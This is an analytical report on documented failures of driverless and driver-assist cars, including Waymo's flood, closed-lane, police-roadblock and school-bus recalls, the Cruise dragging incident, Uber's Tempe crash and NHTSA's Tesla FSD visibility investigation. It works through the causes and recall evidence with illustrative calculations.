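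Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but after a collision it can be worse, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. To choose correctly, the car has to recognise what has happened, but the recognition fault that caused the emergency may still be present. A failed sensor can also impair recognition. BEVFusion detected almost nothing once researchers removed its lidar, so a car that relied on BEVFusion would struggle to find a clear space at the kerb if its lidar failed. A fallback therefore needs either a simpler detector that works with the remaining sensors or a stopping path planned before the fault.

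If the car has stopped safely but can't continue, a remote worker may be able to help. In remote driving, the worker steers over a mobile network. An extra half-second of delay at 13.4 metres a second adds 6.7 metres to the stopping distance, so remote driving suits low speeds. In remote guidance, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still steers and brakes itself. A slow connection then delays the car but doesn't interfere with emergency braking.

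Both methods work only if the car or a monitor detects the problem. A car that misclassifies floodwater as road will not request help. A worker who sees only the car's camera images may also be unable to judge the water's depth and might approve a dangerous path.

### When many cars need help at once

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs one minute of a remote worker's help every two hours. On average, about eight workers are busy, so a team of 15 can cope easily. Then a power cut switches off the traffic lights, and every car asks for help within five minutes. The team can handle 15 requests a minute, so the last car waits for more than an hour. Meanwhile, stationary cars block junctions and cause more requests. Waymo's fleet had similar problems during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

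A power cut can make many cars need help at once, just as fog can impair camera and lidar together, so staffing plans should not treat requests for help as independent. The power cut may also disrupt the mobile network that carries the requests. Hiring more workers helps only up to a point, so the cars also need a safe rule that they can apply alone, such as treating a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Frequent false alarms would overload the workers even on a normal day. If cars called for help whenever a monitor with a 15 per cent false-alarm rate raised a warning, about 150 of every 1,000 cars would be calling at any moment.

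### Narrowing the operational design domain

A company or regulator can also keep cars out of conditions they handle badly. This costs little if the condition is rare. A company that suspends service in thick fog loses almost no business, but suspending it every night would cost far more.

The restriction works best when operators can forecast the condition or mark it on a map. They can close a freeway to the fleet before a trip starts, but a fog bank or a burst water main can appear mid-trip. The car then has to detect that it has left its domain, using sensors that the condition may already have impaired. Operators also have to know which condition to exclude, and they often don't until a car has failed in it.

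A narrower domain also reduces training data. If a company's driverless cars never operate in snow, it needs test drivers to record snowy roads, or the cars will be no better prepared for snow when it wants to lift the restriction. A fleet that suspends service for heavy rain will still have cars on the road when the rain begins, and each must find a place to stop that won't flood.

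## Case reports: floods, closed lanes, poor visibility and power cuts

Waymo's driverless cars have driven into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, tried to pass a police roadblock, and shut down during a power cut. The US regulator is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver supervises. Few of these failures seem to have begun with a bad forecast of another road user's path.

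### How much a recall filing reveals

Most of the detail about Waymo's failures comes from safety recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect and files the correction with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For a driverless fleet, this usually means new software or tighter limits on where the cars may go.

Manufacturers write their own recall filings, so NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on the flood, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on closed freeway lanes, are Waymo's accounts rather than the regulator's. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in both filings. It was still blank when Waymo amended the closed-lane filing on 2 July, more than three weeks after deciding on the recall. Anyone who assigns these failures to one of the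 five stages therefore has to infer the cause from a one-sentence description of the defect, a list of dates and the remedy.

The filings give 3,791 and 3,871 as the number of vehicles with the defect, counting every car that carried the software. The flood filing describes one car that malfunctioned, and the closed-lane filing describes 13 entries into construction zones.

Many news reports repeat the filings, so their agreement adds little evidence. Passengers' videos, police statements and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) are more independent sources. Waymo's account is more credible where it reflects badly on the company, such as its admission that a car detected floodwater and kept going, although that admission also makes the car's sensors look good.

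### A flood in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the filing, it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The water swept the car away, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, which gives the date as 21 April.

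This looks like a failure at the decision stage. The sensors detected the water, the software recognised that it might be impassable, and the car did not need to predict anyone's path. Some doubt remains about recognition, because Waymo did not disclose what probability the software assigned to the water being deep, and a car's sensors measure depth poorly.

Slowing down in shallow water keeps the tyres from skimming over the surface, but it does little in deep water. A 2.2-tonne car that covers nine square metres displaces its own weight once the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside. At that depth, the car floats at any speed if little water has leaked in, and a current can push it off the road even before it floats.

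A planner that compared expected costs would have stopped even if deep water was unlikely. If losing the car costs 100 times as much as stopping to ask a remote worker for help, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 1 per cent. But if the chance is just above 1 per cent, about 99 stops in 100 will be unnecessary.

FOX 7 Austin also reported a stop that may have been unnecessary. In early May, a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water over the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

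On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter a flood without changing how they would respond to one.

The restriction soon proved too narrow. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). CBS News also gives flooded streets as the reason for the pause in Georgia and Texas. Some of the flooded streets may have been slower ones that the April restriction did not cover. Even so, Waymo went from avoiding selected roads to suspending service in whole cities within about a month, which suggests that it could not predict well enough which roads would flood.

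Waymo wrote on 6 May that it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended filing that described the remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed the remedy, so its cars may still respond to floods as they did before.

### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

When Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its engineers expected construction zones to be difficult. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said at the launch press event that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

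The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes an earlier case in which six Waymo cars got stuck at a closed approach to Highway 101. The first pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and other cars, some driven by people, followed it in. Pulling over was the intended fallback, but the car then couldn't leave because the only other route was the freeway. Waymo then required a human at the wheel on freeways, so that route was outside the car's operational design domain.

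The 2026 entries into construction zones began in Phoenix, with one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs. The filing describes the zones as pre-planned, so Waymo could in principle have put the closures on its maps in advance. The failure was in recognition, which includes mapping.

Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The measures had not prevented this second kind of entry, which happened within about a month of the first.

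A passenger, Elliot Slade, was probably in one of the seven cars. He said that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. SFist reports that a second video he posted shows a remote operator taking over before the car sped up. If so, the fallback stage may also have contributed, though the filing does not mention it.

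Waymo blamed the May entries on failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults occur at different stages, recognition and decision, but can produce the same movement. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 40 to braking hard behind a merging lorry and 100 to driving in a closed lane. If the recognition software gives a 30 per cent chance that the lane is closed, driving between the cones has an expected penalty of 30, so the car does that instead of braking. It would have stayed out if the software had put the chance above 40 per cent, or if the planner had set the closed-lane penalty above about 133, and a video of the swerve can't show which number was wrong.

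The June software update addressed both faults by improving the recognition of freeway construction zones and ranking them higher among the hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, which shortens its stopping distance even if recognition remains uncertain. On a dry road, with the delay and braking assumed earlier for a pedestrian behind a van, a car needs about 69 metres to stop from 29 metres a second (65 miles an hour), but about 21 metres from 15 metres a second. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote workers do more if a car enters one.

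All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. According to the filing, the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the start to 29 July, in Phoenix. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent the cars onto freeways without passengers.

### Eleven more incidents after the update

The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the next filing, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury.

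The California DMV cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that entry to 5 November, so the three incidents of 9 November appear to be separate. If the filing counts the three Burlingame cars as one incident, more than eleven cars were involved in total.

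The recurrence shows that the June remedy did not eliminate entries into closed lanes and that Waymo did not discover this in its checks before the return to freeways. The remedy may still have made such entries less common, but judging that would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

Suppose the cars passed 2,000 freeway closures in the spring and entered 13, a rate of 6.5 per 1,000. The same eleven incidents in the autumn could then mean very different things:

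| Closures passed in the autumn | Incidents per 1,000 closures | Change since the spring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 69% higher |
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 15% lower |
| 8,000 | 1.4 | 79% lower |

Exposure may well have risen. The number of cars recalled grew from 3,871 in the June filing to 4,488 in November, and Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the period covered by the spring total.

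Waymo has published one figure for how often its cars encounter construction zones. When it paused freeway rides in May, it said that its cars safely navigate these zones more than 10,000 times a day, SFist reports. At that rate, they would have passed through construction zones 400,000 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, with one incident for every 36,000 passes. But the figure is not limited to freeways, and many of the zones may have left the car's lane open. If only one pass in 100 involved a freeway closure, the rate would be one incident for about every 360 of those passes.

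The counts are also less informative than they look because the entries came in groups, with all 13 in the spring happening on three dates. If several cars met the same confusing layout on one night, they tested the software on only one situation. One car may also lead others in, as happened in 2024. If a planner partly infers where the road goes from other vehicles, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected forecasting models do, it might treat a car behind the cones as a sign that the lane is open.

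It is also unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove through gaps between cones. "Closed lane" covers many arrangements of signs, cones, lorries and temporary markings, so engineers can fix how the cars handle several of them and still meet others. Koopman's heavy-tail argument predicts this pattern, although a faulty fix would produce the same count.

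### California's freeway ban

The DMV's order of 11 November covers both passenger service and driverless testing and has no end date. The department based it on what it calls "recurring incursions" into zones with workers present. It imposed the ban without waiting for a failure rate, which is reasonable because a car travelling at freeway speed could kill a road worker.

Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets too. It filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, along with recall 26E087, which concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo is still working on the closed-lane remedy, and its driverless cars are staying off freeways until it is ready. Removing freeways from the operational design domain is therefore the only change certain to have held.

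To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News. The department has not publicly specified a number of miles or a permitted error rate. If it wanted 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would have to show that they had encountered about 3,000 without entering any. The closures would also have to vary, since 3,000 passes of the same cones would test only one layout.

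Waymo can still drive on California's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Those drives would provide some of the evidence if the company counts every time the specialist stops the car from entering a closed lane. Waymo could also simulate closures, but only in layouts that someone has thought to build.

### The rolling police roadblock

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that others could clear debris. Officers hold traffic back by weaving slowly across the lanes ahead of it with their lights on, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A driverless Waymo car sped past the traffic behind the officers and tried to get round the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars.

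The Waymo car evidently sensed the patrol cars, since it tried to steer around them, but it did not treat them as a roadblock. An object list might describe a patrol car as a slow vehicle that is changing lanes, and each lane change opens a gap beside it. A planner that searches for clear road would treat that gap as a chance to overtake, although the officers intend nobody to use it. The fault may lie in recognition, if the software did not identify the roadblock, or in the decision stage, if it did but still planned to pass.

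A better motion forecast might have made things worse, because the car could have timed its overtaking better if the software had predicted exactly when each gap would open. Worst-case planning might not have prevented the overtaking either, because a path can avoid collisions and still disobey an officer.

The June update included a better response to emergency vehicles for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone. A rolling roadblock may have no cones, signs or workers to trigger this response. Hogan was confused by his first roadblock, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the officers. People can work out from general knowledge that they shouldn't pass a police car weaving across the road with its lights on. A driving system needs either that knowledge or a rule for this manoeuvre.

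The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker. If officers could stop a car remotely, or reach someone who can, they would have a fallback that does not depend on the car understanding the situation. The ban keeps driverless cars away from freeway roadblocks in California for now.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's cars also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CBS News lists this among the fleet's failures but does not give the cause. The most likely explanation is that the cars had to queue for remote help because many of them reached dark traffic lights at about the same time.

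If this account is right, the cars detected the dark traffic lights, since they sent queries about them, but the fallback failed. A loss of mobile coverage could also have stopped many cars at once.

Records of the requests could show which explanation is right. If the remote workers had too much to do, the first cars would have received quick answers and later ones would have waited longer and longer. If the network failed, even the first cars in the affected streets would have received no answer. Adding staff would help only if the workers were overloaded. Having the cars treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign would help in both cases.

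An operator can prepare for a power cut without knowing exactly when it will happen. It could test a fleet by simulating failed traffic lights across a district and measuring how long the last car waits. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to CBS News. Crowds and street closures pose a different problem from failed traffic lights, so that disruption doesn't show that any changes made after the power cut were ineffective.

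### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on the human driver to watch the road and be ready to step in. When glare or dust obscures the cameras' view, the system has to detect that its input has deteriorated and warn the driver early enough for them to take over.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). It covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA (2026) describes the focus as whether the system can detect deteriorating visibility and alert the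 driver "with sufficient time to respond."

Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents that may be connected with the problem, including a fatal crash, and six further crashes under review. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software to detect poor visibility as part of that change. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is a failure of sensing or recognition that leaves the later stages with an apparently empty lane, while the lack of a warning is a failure of fallback.

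How much warning a driver needs depends on how attentive they are. At 29 metres a second, an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers about 44 metres before braking. An inattentive driver may need half a minute, in which the car covers about 870 metres. No camera could give that much notice of a sudden dust cloud. Low sun is easier to anticipate, because software can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and the car's location. By comparing that position with the direction of the road ahead, a system could warn the driver before the car rounds a bend into the glare.

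Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. If so, it would probably not have changed the other six. The 3.2 million figure is a count of cars, not of miles driven with FSD in glare, dust or fog, so there is no basis for calculating a crash rate.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks for more data on cases in which FSD may have failed to warn the driver in time. The investigation was still open that autumn. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as an engineering analysis in its account of an October crash. NHTSA has not established that the whole fleet has a defect, and the nine incidents may not all have the same cause.

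People outside Tesla and NHTSA can do little to check whether newer versions do better. In crash reports for two fatal freeway collisions, Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. Without version numbers, outsiders can't compare crashes before and after an update. Electrek adds that NHTSA suspects Tesla of underreporting crashes in poor visibility, which would make the system look safer than it is.

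Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The crash did not involve fog or dust. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, though the car's data logs may show whether it was. If his account is correct, the car failed to respond to the closure while the driver was asleep and unable to take over.

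## Case reports: pedestrians, police officers and school buses

Forecasting should matter more in cases involving pedestrians, police officers and bus drivers than in those involving floodwater or traffic cones, because people choose where to go. Wrong forecasts contributed to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and to Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses in 2025. A Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian and a Waymo car that moved off against a police officer's signal had instead each lost track of something already detected.

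Some of the evidence is also more independent than the recall filings on floods and closed lanes, because it comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency separate from NHTSA that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order a recall. It has finished investigating the Tempe crash, but its accounts of two Waymo incidents from January 2026 are preliminary.

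### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She was crossing from the left, and the car was in the far right lane.

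The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time and can stop on a dry road in less than 30. The sensors had therefore done their job early enough. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* describe what the software did next:

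| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object and labelled it a vehicle, without recognising that it was moving |
| The next few seconds | Switched between labels such as vehicle, bicycle and "other", and restarted the track each time |
| 1.5 seconds | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to avoid a collision by braking |

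Uber's software restarted an object's track whenever its label changed, discarding the earlier positions. This was harmful because a car has to work out speed from a series of positions. Suppose a lidar measures a pedestrian's position ten times a second, with a typical error of ten centimetres. A speed calculated from two successive measurements then has an error of about 1.4 metres a second, which is as large as walking speed. If the measurements are a full second apart, the error falls to about 0.14 metres a second, which is small enough to show that the pedestrian is moving. After each restart, Uber's software was again unable to tell a pedestrian from a parked object.

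A tracker could have kept Herzberg's earlier positions when the software reclassified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, since they did not depend on the label. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered nearly eight metres, or about two lanes, between the first detection and the impact. A straight line through her positions would have led into the car's path.

Even a stable label might not have been enough. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could not infer that Herzberg meant to cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. A worst-case planner that assumes lawful behaviour could make a similar mistake.

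The system's first error before the crash was in recognition. Its forecast then failed because it depended on the object's label and on a list of places where people cross. The human fallback also failed. According to WNYC, Tempe police determined that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show.

The Uber crash is weak evidence about current cars. Uber's system was still in development, and it is straightforward to make a system keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes, though the history can still have gaps if the system intermittently fails to detect the object.

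### Cruise in San Francisco: a pedestrian the car lost after hitting her

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car, about one car length ahead of it. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle.

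Exponent also concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident, as Carrier Management (2024) reports. The car detected the other vehicle hitting the pedestrian and slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her. The conclusion is reasonable for the direction in which she was thrown, which no forecasting model could have predicted. It is less convincing as a reason for the car not slowing earlier. A driver who sees a pedestrian in front of the car in the next lane may well brake without knowing what will happen. With only a car length between them, braking earlier might have reduced the impact speed without preventing the impact.

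The worse errors came after the impact. The woman fell, and most of her body was out of the lidar's view. The car ran over her with its left wheel, then stopped. It should have stayed there, but the software classed the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. It started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to the review, the car misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane beside the kerb, so there was little need to pull over, but it did not register this. A wide-angle camera also captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

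The car therefore failed to correctly identify the type of impact, its own position and the woman's location. Its fallback system then carried out a manoeuvre that would have been sensible after a minor knock from another car.

The software could have inferred the pedestrian's likely position without detecting her again. It had been tracking her right in front of the car, and her track ended as the car hit something, so she was most likely against the car or under it. A cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision near a tracked person until the software or a remote worker has found that person. The stopped car would block a lane, sometimes for no reason.

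Nearly all of these details come from Exponent, which Cruise paid, and the public version of its technical report is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes. The findings about the visible legs and the wrong impact type are credible because they embarrassed Cruise, but the conclusion that the crash was unpredictable deserves more scrutiny because it helped the company.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said one reason was that it had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Koopman reports that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it then cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

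### A police officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car crashed after stopping at a junction on a police officer's signal and then driving into the junction while the officer was out of its view. The crash led to safety recall 26E087.

AutoSpies, a car-news site, gives the fullest account of the filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Cross-traffic briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

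A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), very probably describes the same event, although the day is blacked out. At 10:01 on a cloudy morning in May, police officers were directing traffic at a junction in Austin. The Waymo car stopped, waited for cross-traffic to clear and moved off. An officer had directed another car into the junction, and the two cars collided while the Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed.

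The report doesn't mention that an officer had signalled the Waymo car to stop. An analyst with only the report would probably class the crash as a failure to give way or a bad forecast of the other car's path. According to the recall, the fault occurred earlier, when the car failed to keep the officer's order in memory after recognising it.

An object list contains the objects that the sensors detect now and those that the tracker keeps for a short time after they disappear from view. A police officer's order to stop stays in force until the officer cancels it, even if a lorry hides the officer for longer than that. If the software stores the order only as a property of a visible officer, it loses the order when it drops the officer from the list.

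The software also needs to tell whether an officer is hidden or has left. Suppose it puts the chance that the officer's order still stands at 95 per cent, and the only alternative is that the officer has gone. If a lorry blocks the view, the car would see no officer in either case, so the chance should stay at 95 per cent. If the view is clear and the cameras miss a visible officer only one time in 50, detecting no officer should lower the chance to about 28 per cent, because the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1. Software that treats both situations as "no officer detected" will lower the chance to 28 per cent even when a lorry is blocking the view.

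The officer's signal to stop was also evidence that vehicles might be coming, even though the car couldn't detect any. An officer who holds back one stream of cars is usually letting another through.

If the car kept obeying an officer's order to stop indefinitely, it would be stranded if the officer walked away unseen. Instead, it could wait until it had a clear view of where the officer had been standing, and ask a remote worker if the wait became too long.

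Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed it on 6 November, six months after the crash. It is too early to judge whether the update works. Waymo's closed-lane update had also seemed complete in June.

### School buses and a change in how the software forecasts

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

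Waymo explains the fault in the defect description of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), though the field for the cause is blank, as in the filings on floods and closed lanes. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a stopped Waymo car might be in a bus's way, it moved the car on.

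The feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. For example, the old method might have estimated a 20 per cent chance that a stopped school bus was trying to pull out past the Waymo car, and the new method 60 per cent. If the feature acts on any estimate above 50 per cent, the new estimate would make the car drive off.

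This is the clearest case of a forecasting fault in Waymo's recalls. But the correct action did not depend on the forecast, because drivers must wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing, whatever the bus does next. Accordingly, Waymo's updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of a vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. In its filing, Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but describes no correction to the forecasts.

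The fault also supports Koopman's warning that a software update can invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's cars may have passed many school buses correctly before that release, but those encounters were no evidence of how the new forecasts would interact with an old feature.

Waymo's monitoring found the earliest known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Georgia. Waymo decided to issue an urgent update on 30 October and had installed it on every affected car by 17 November. On 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

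### School-bus violations after the update

The Austin school district documented 19 incidents, more than Waymo's 12 citations. In an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, referred to those 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

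The district said violations continued after the updates, with five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, but the December one came two weeks after the last installation.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case, which occurred in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle went past before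 the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The car had correctly stopped, but the worker it contacted for help overruled that decision. Better forecasting would not have prevented this violation, but a different design for the help request might have. If the software had already identified the bus's signals as possibly active, it could have kept the car stopped until its own sensors detected that the bus had retracted its arms, regardless of the worker's reply. The car would have had to wait only until the children had boarded.

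Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. Human drivers break this rule too, but a count at one bus stop can't show who breaks it more often.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the software update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA kept the total confidential and has not concluded that the remedy failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

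Even if most of the violations came after the update, the weekly rate may have fallen, because the period after the update was much longer. Schools were open for about eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, and for perhaps 35 weeks between then and the start of the query. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 violations, 60 of them after the update. The weekly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.7. It would have risen only if more than about 80 of the 100 came after the update. This comparison ignores any change in how much the cars drove. Any violations after the update would still show that it did not solve the whole problem.

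Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, because someone has to record and report a violation, and Waymo's earliest known case led to no citation. Schools were also on summer holiday for a good part of that period. As with the closed lanes, a rate of violations per encounter would be more informative.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

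At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the event from a school surveillance camera and the car's own video.

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour). It braked, but the area near its right headlight hit her.

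Accounts differ on where the Suburban was. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened investigation PE26001 five days after the crash, describes a double-parked vehicle. The NTSB's later account, based on video, places it in the queue. This matters for forecasting because children often get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time, so the software could have assigned a high chance to some child stepping out.

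Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour before contact. The company also said its "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The NTSB has confirmed the initial speed but has not published an impact speed.

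Waymo's claim about human drivers is plausible as far as reaction time goes. If the car began braking after 0.3 seconds and then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, as assumed for the earlier stopping distances, it must have been about six metres away when the girl came into view to hit her at 6 miles an hour. A driver who began braking after 0.6 seconds would have hit her at 14 miles an hour, which matches Waymo's figure. Many attentive drivers would take longer than that to react, so Waymo does not seem to have compared its car with an unusually slow human.

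But the comparison appears to give the human driver the same speed as the Waymo car. On the same assumptions, the impact depends at least as much on speed as on reaction time:

| Speed when the girl appears | Impact speed, braking after 0.3 seconds | Impact speed, braking after 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
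| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

If Waymo's figure for the impact speed is correct, the car would have stopped before reaching her had it been traveling at 15 mph. This holds for any delay and braking force, provided they are the same at both starting speeds. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph gives 289 − 36, or 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives 225.

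The car was well below the 25-mile-an-hour speed limit at the point of impact, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The published figures don't show that the car broke the lower limit, because gentle acceleration after the zone could have brought it from 15 to 17 miles an hour. Based on the same figures, staying at 15 for about two more seconds could have prevented the collision.

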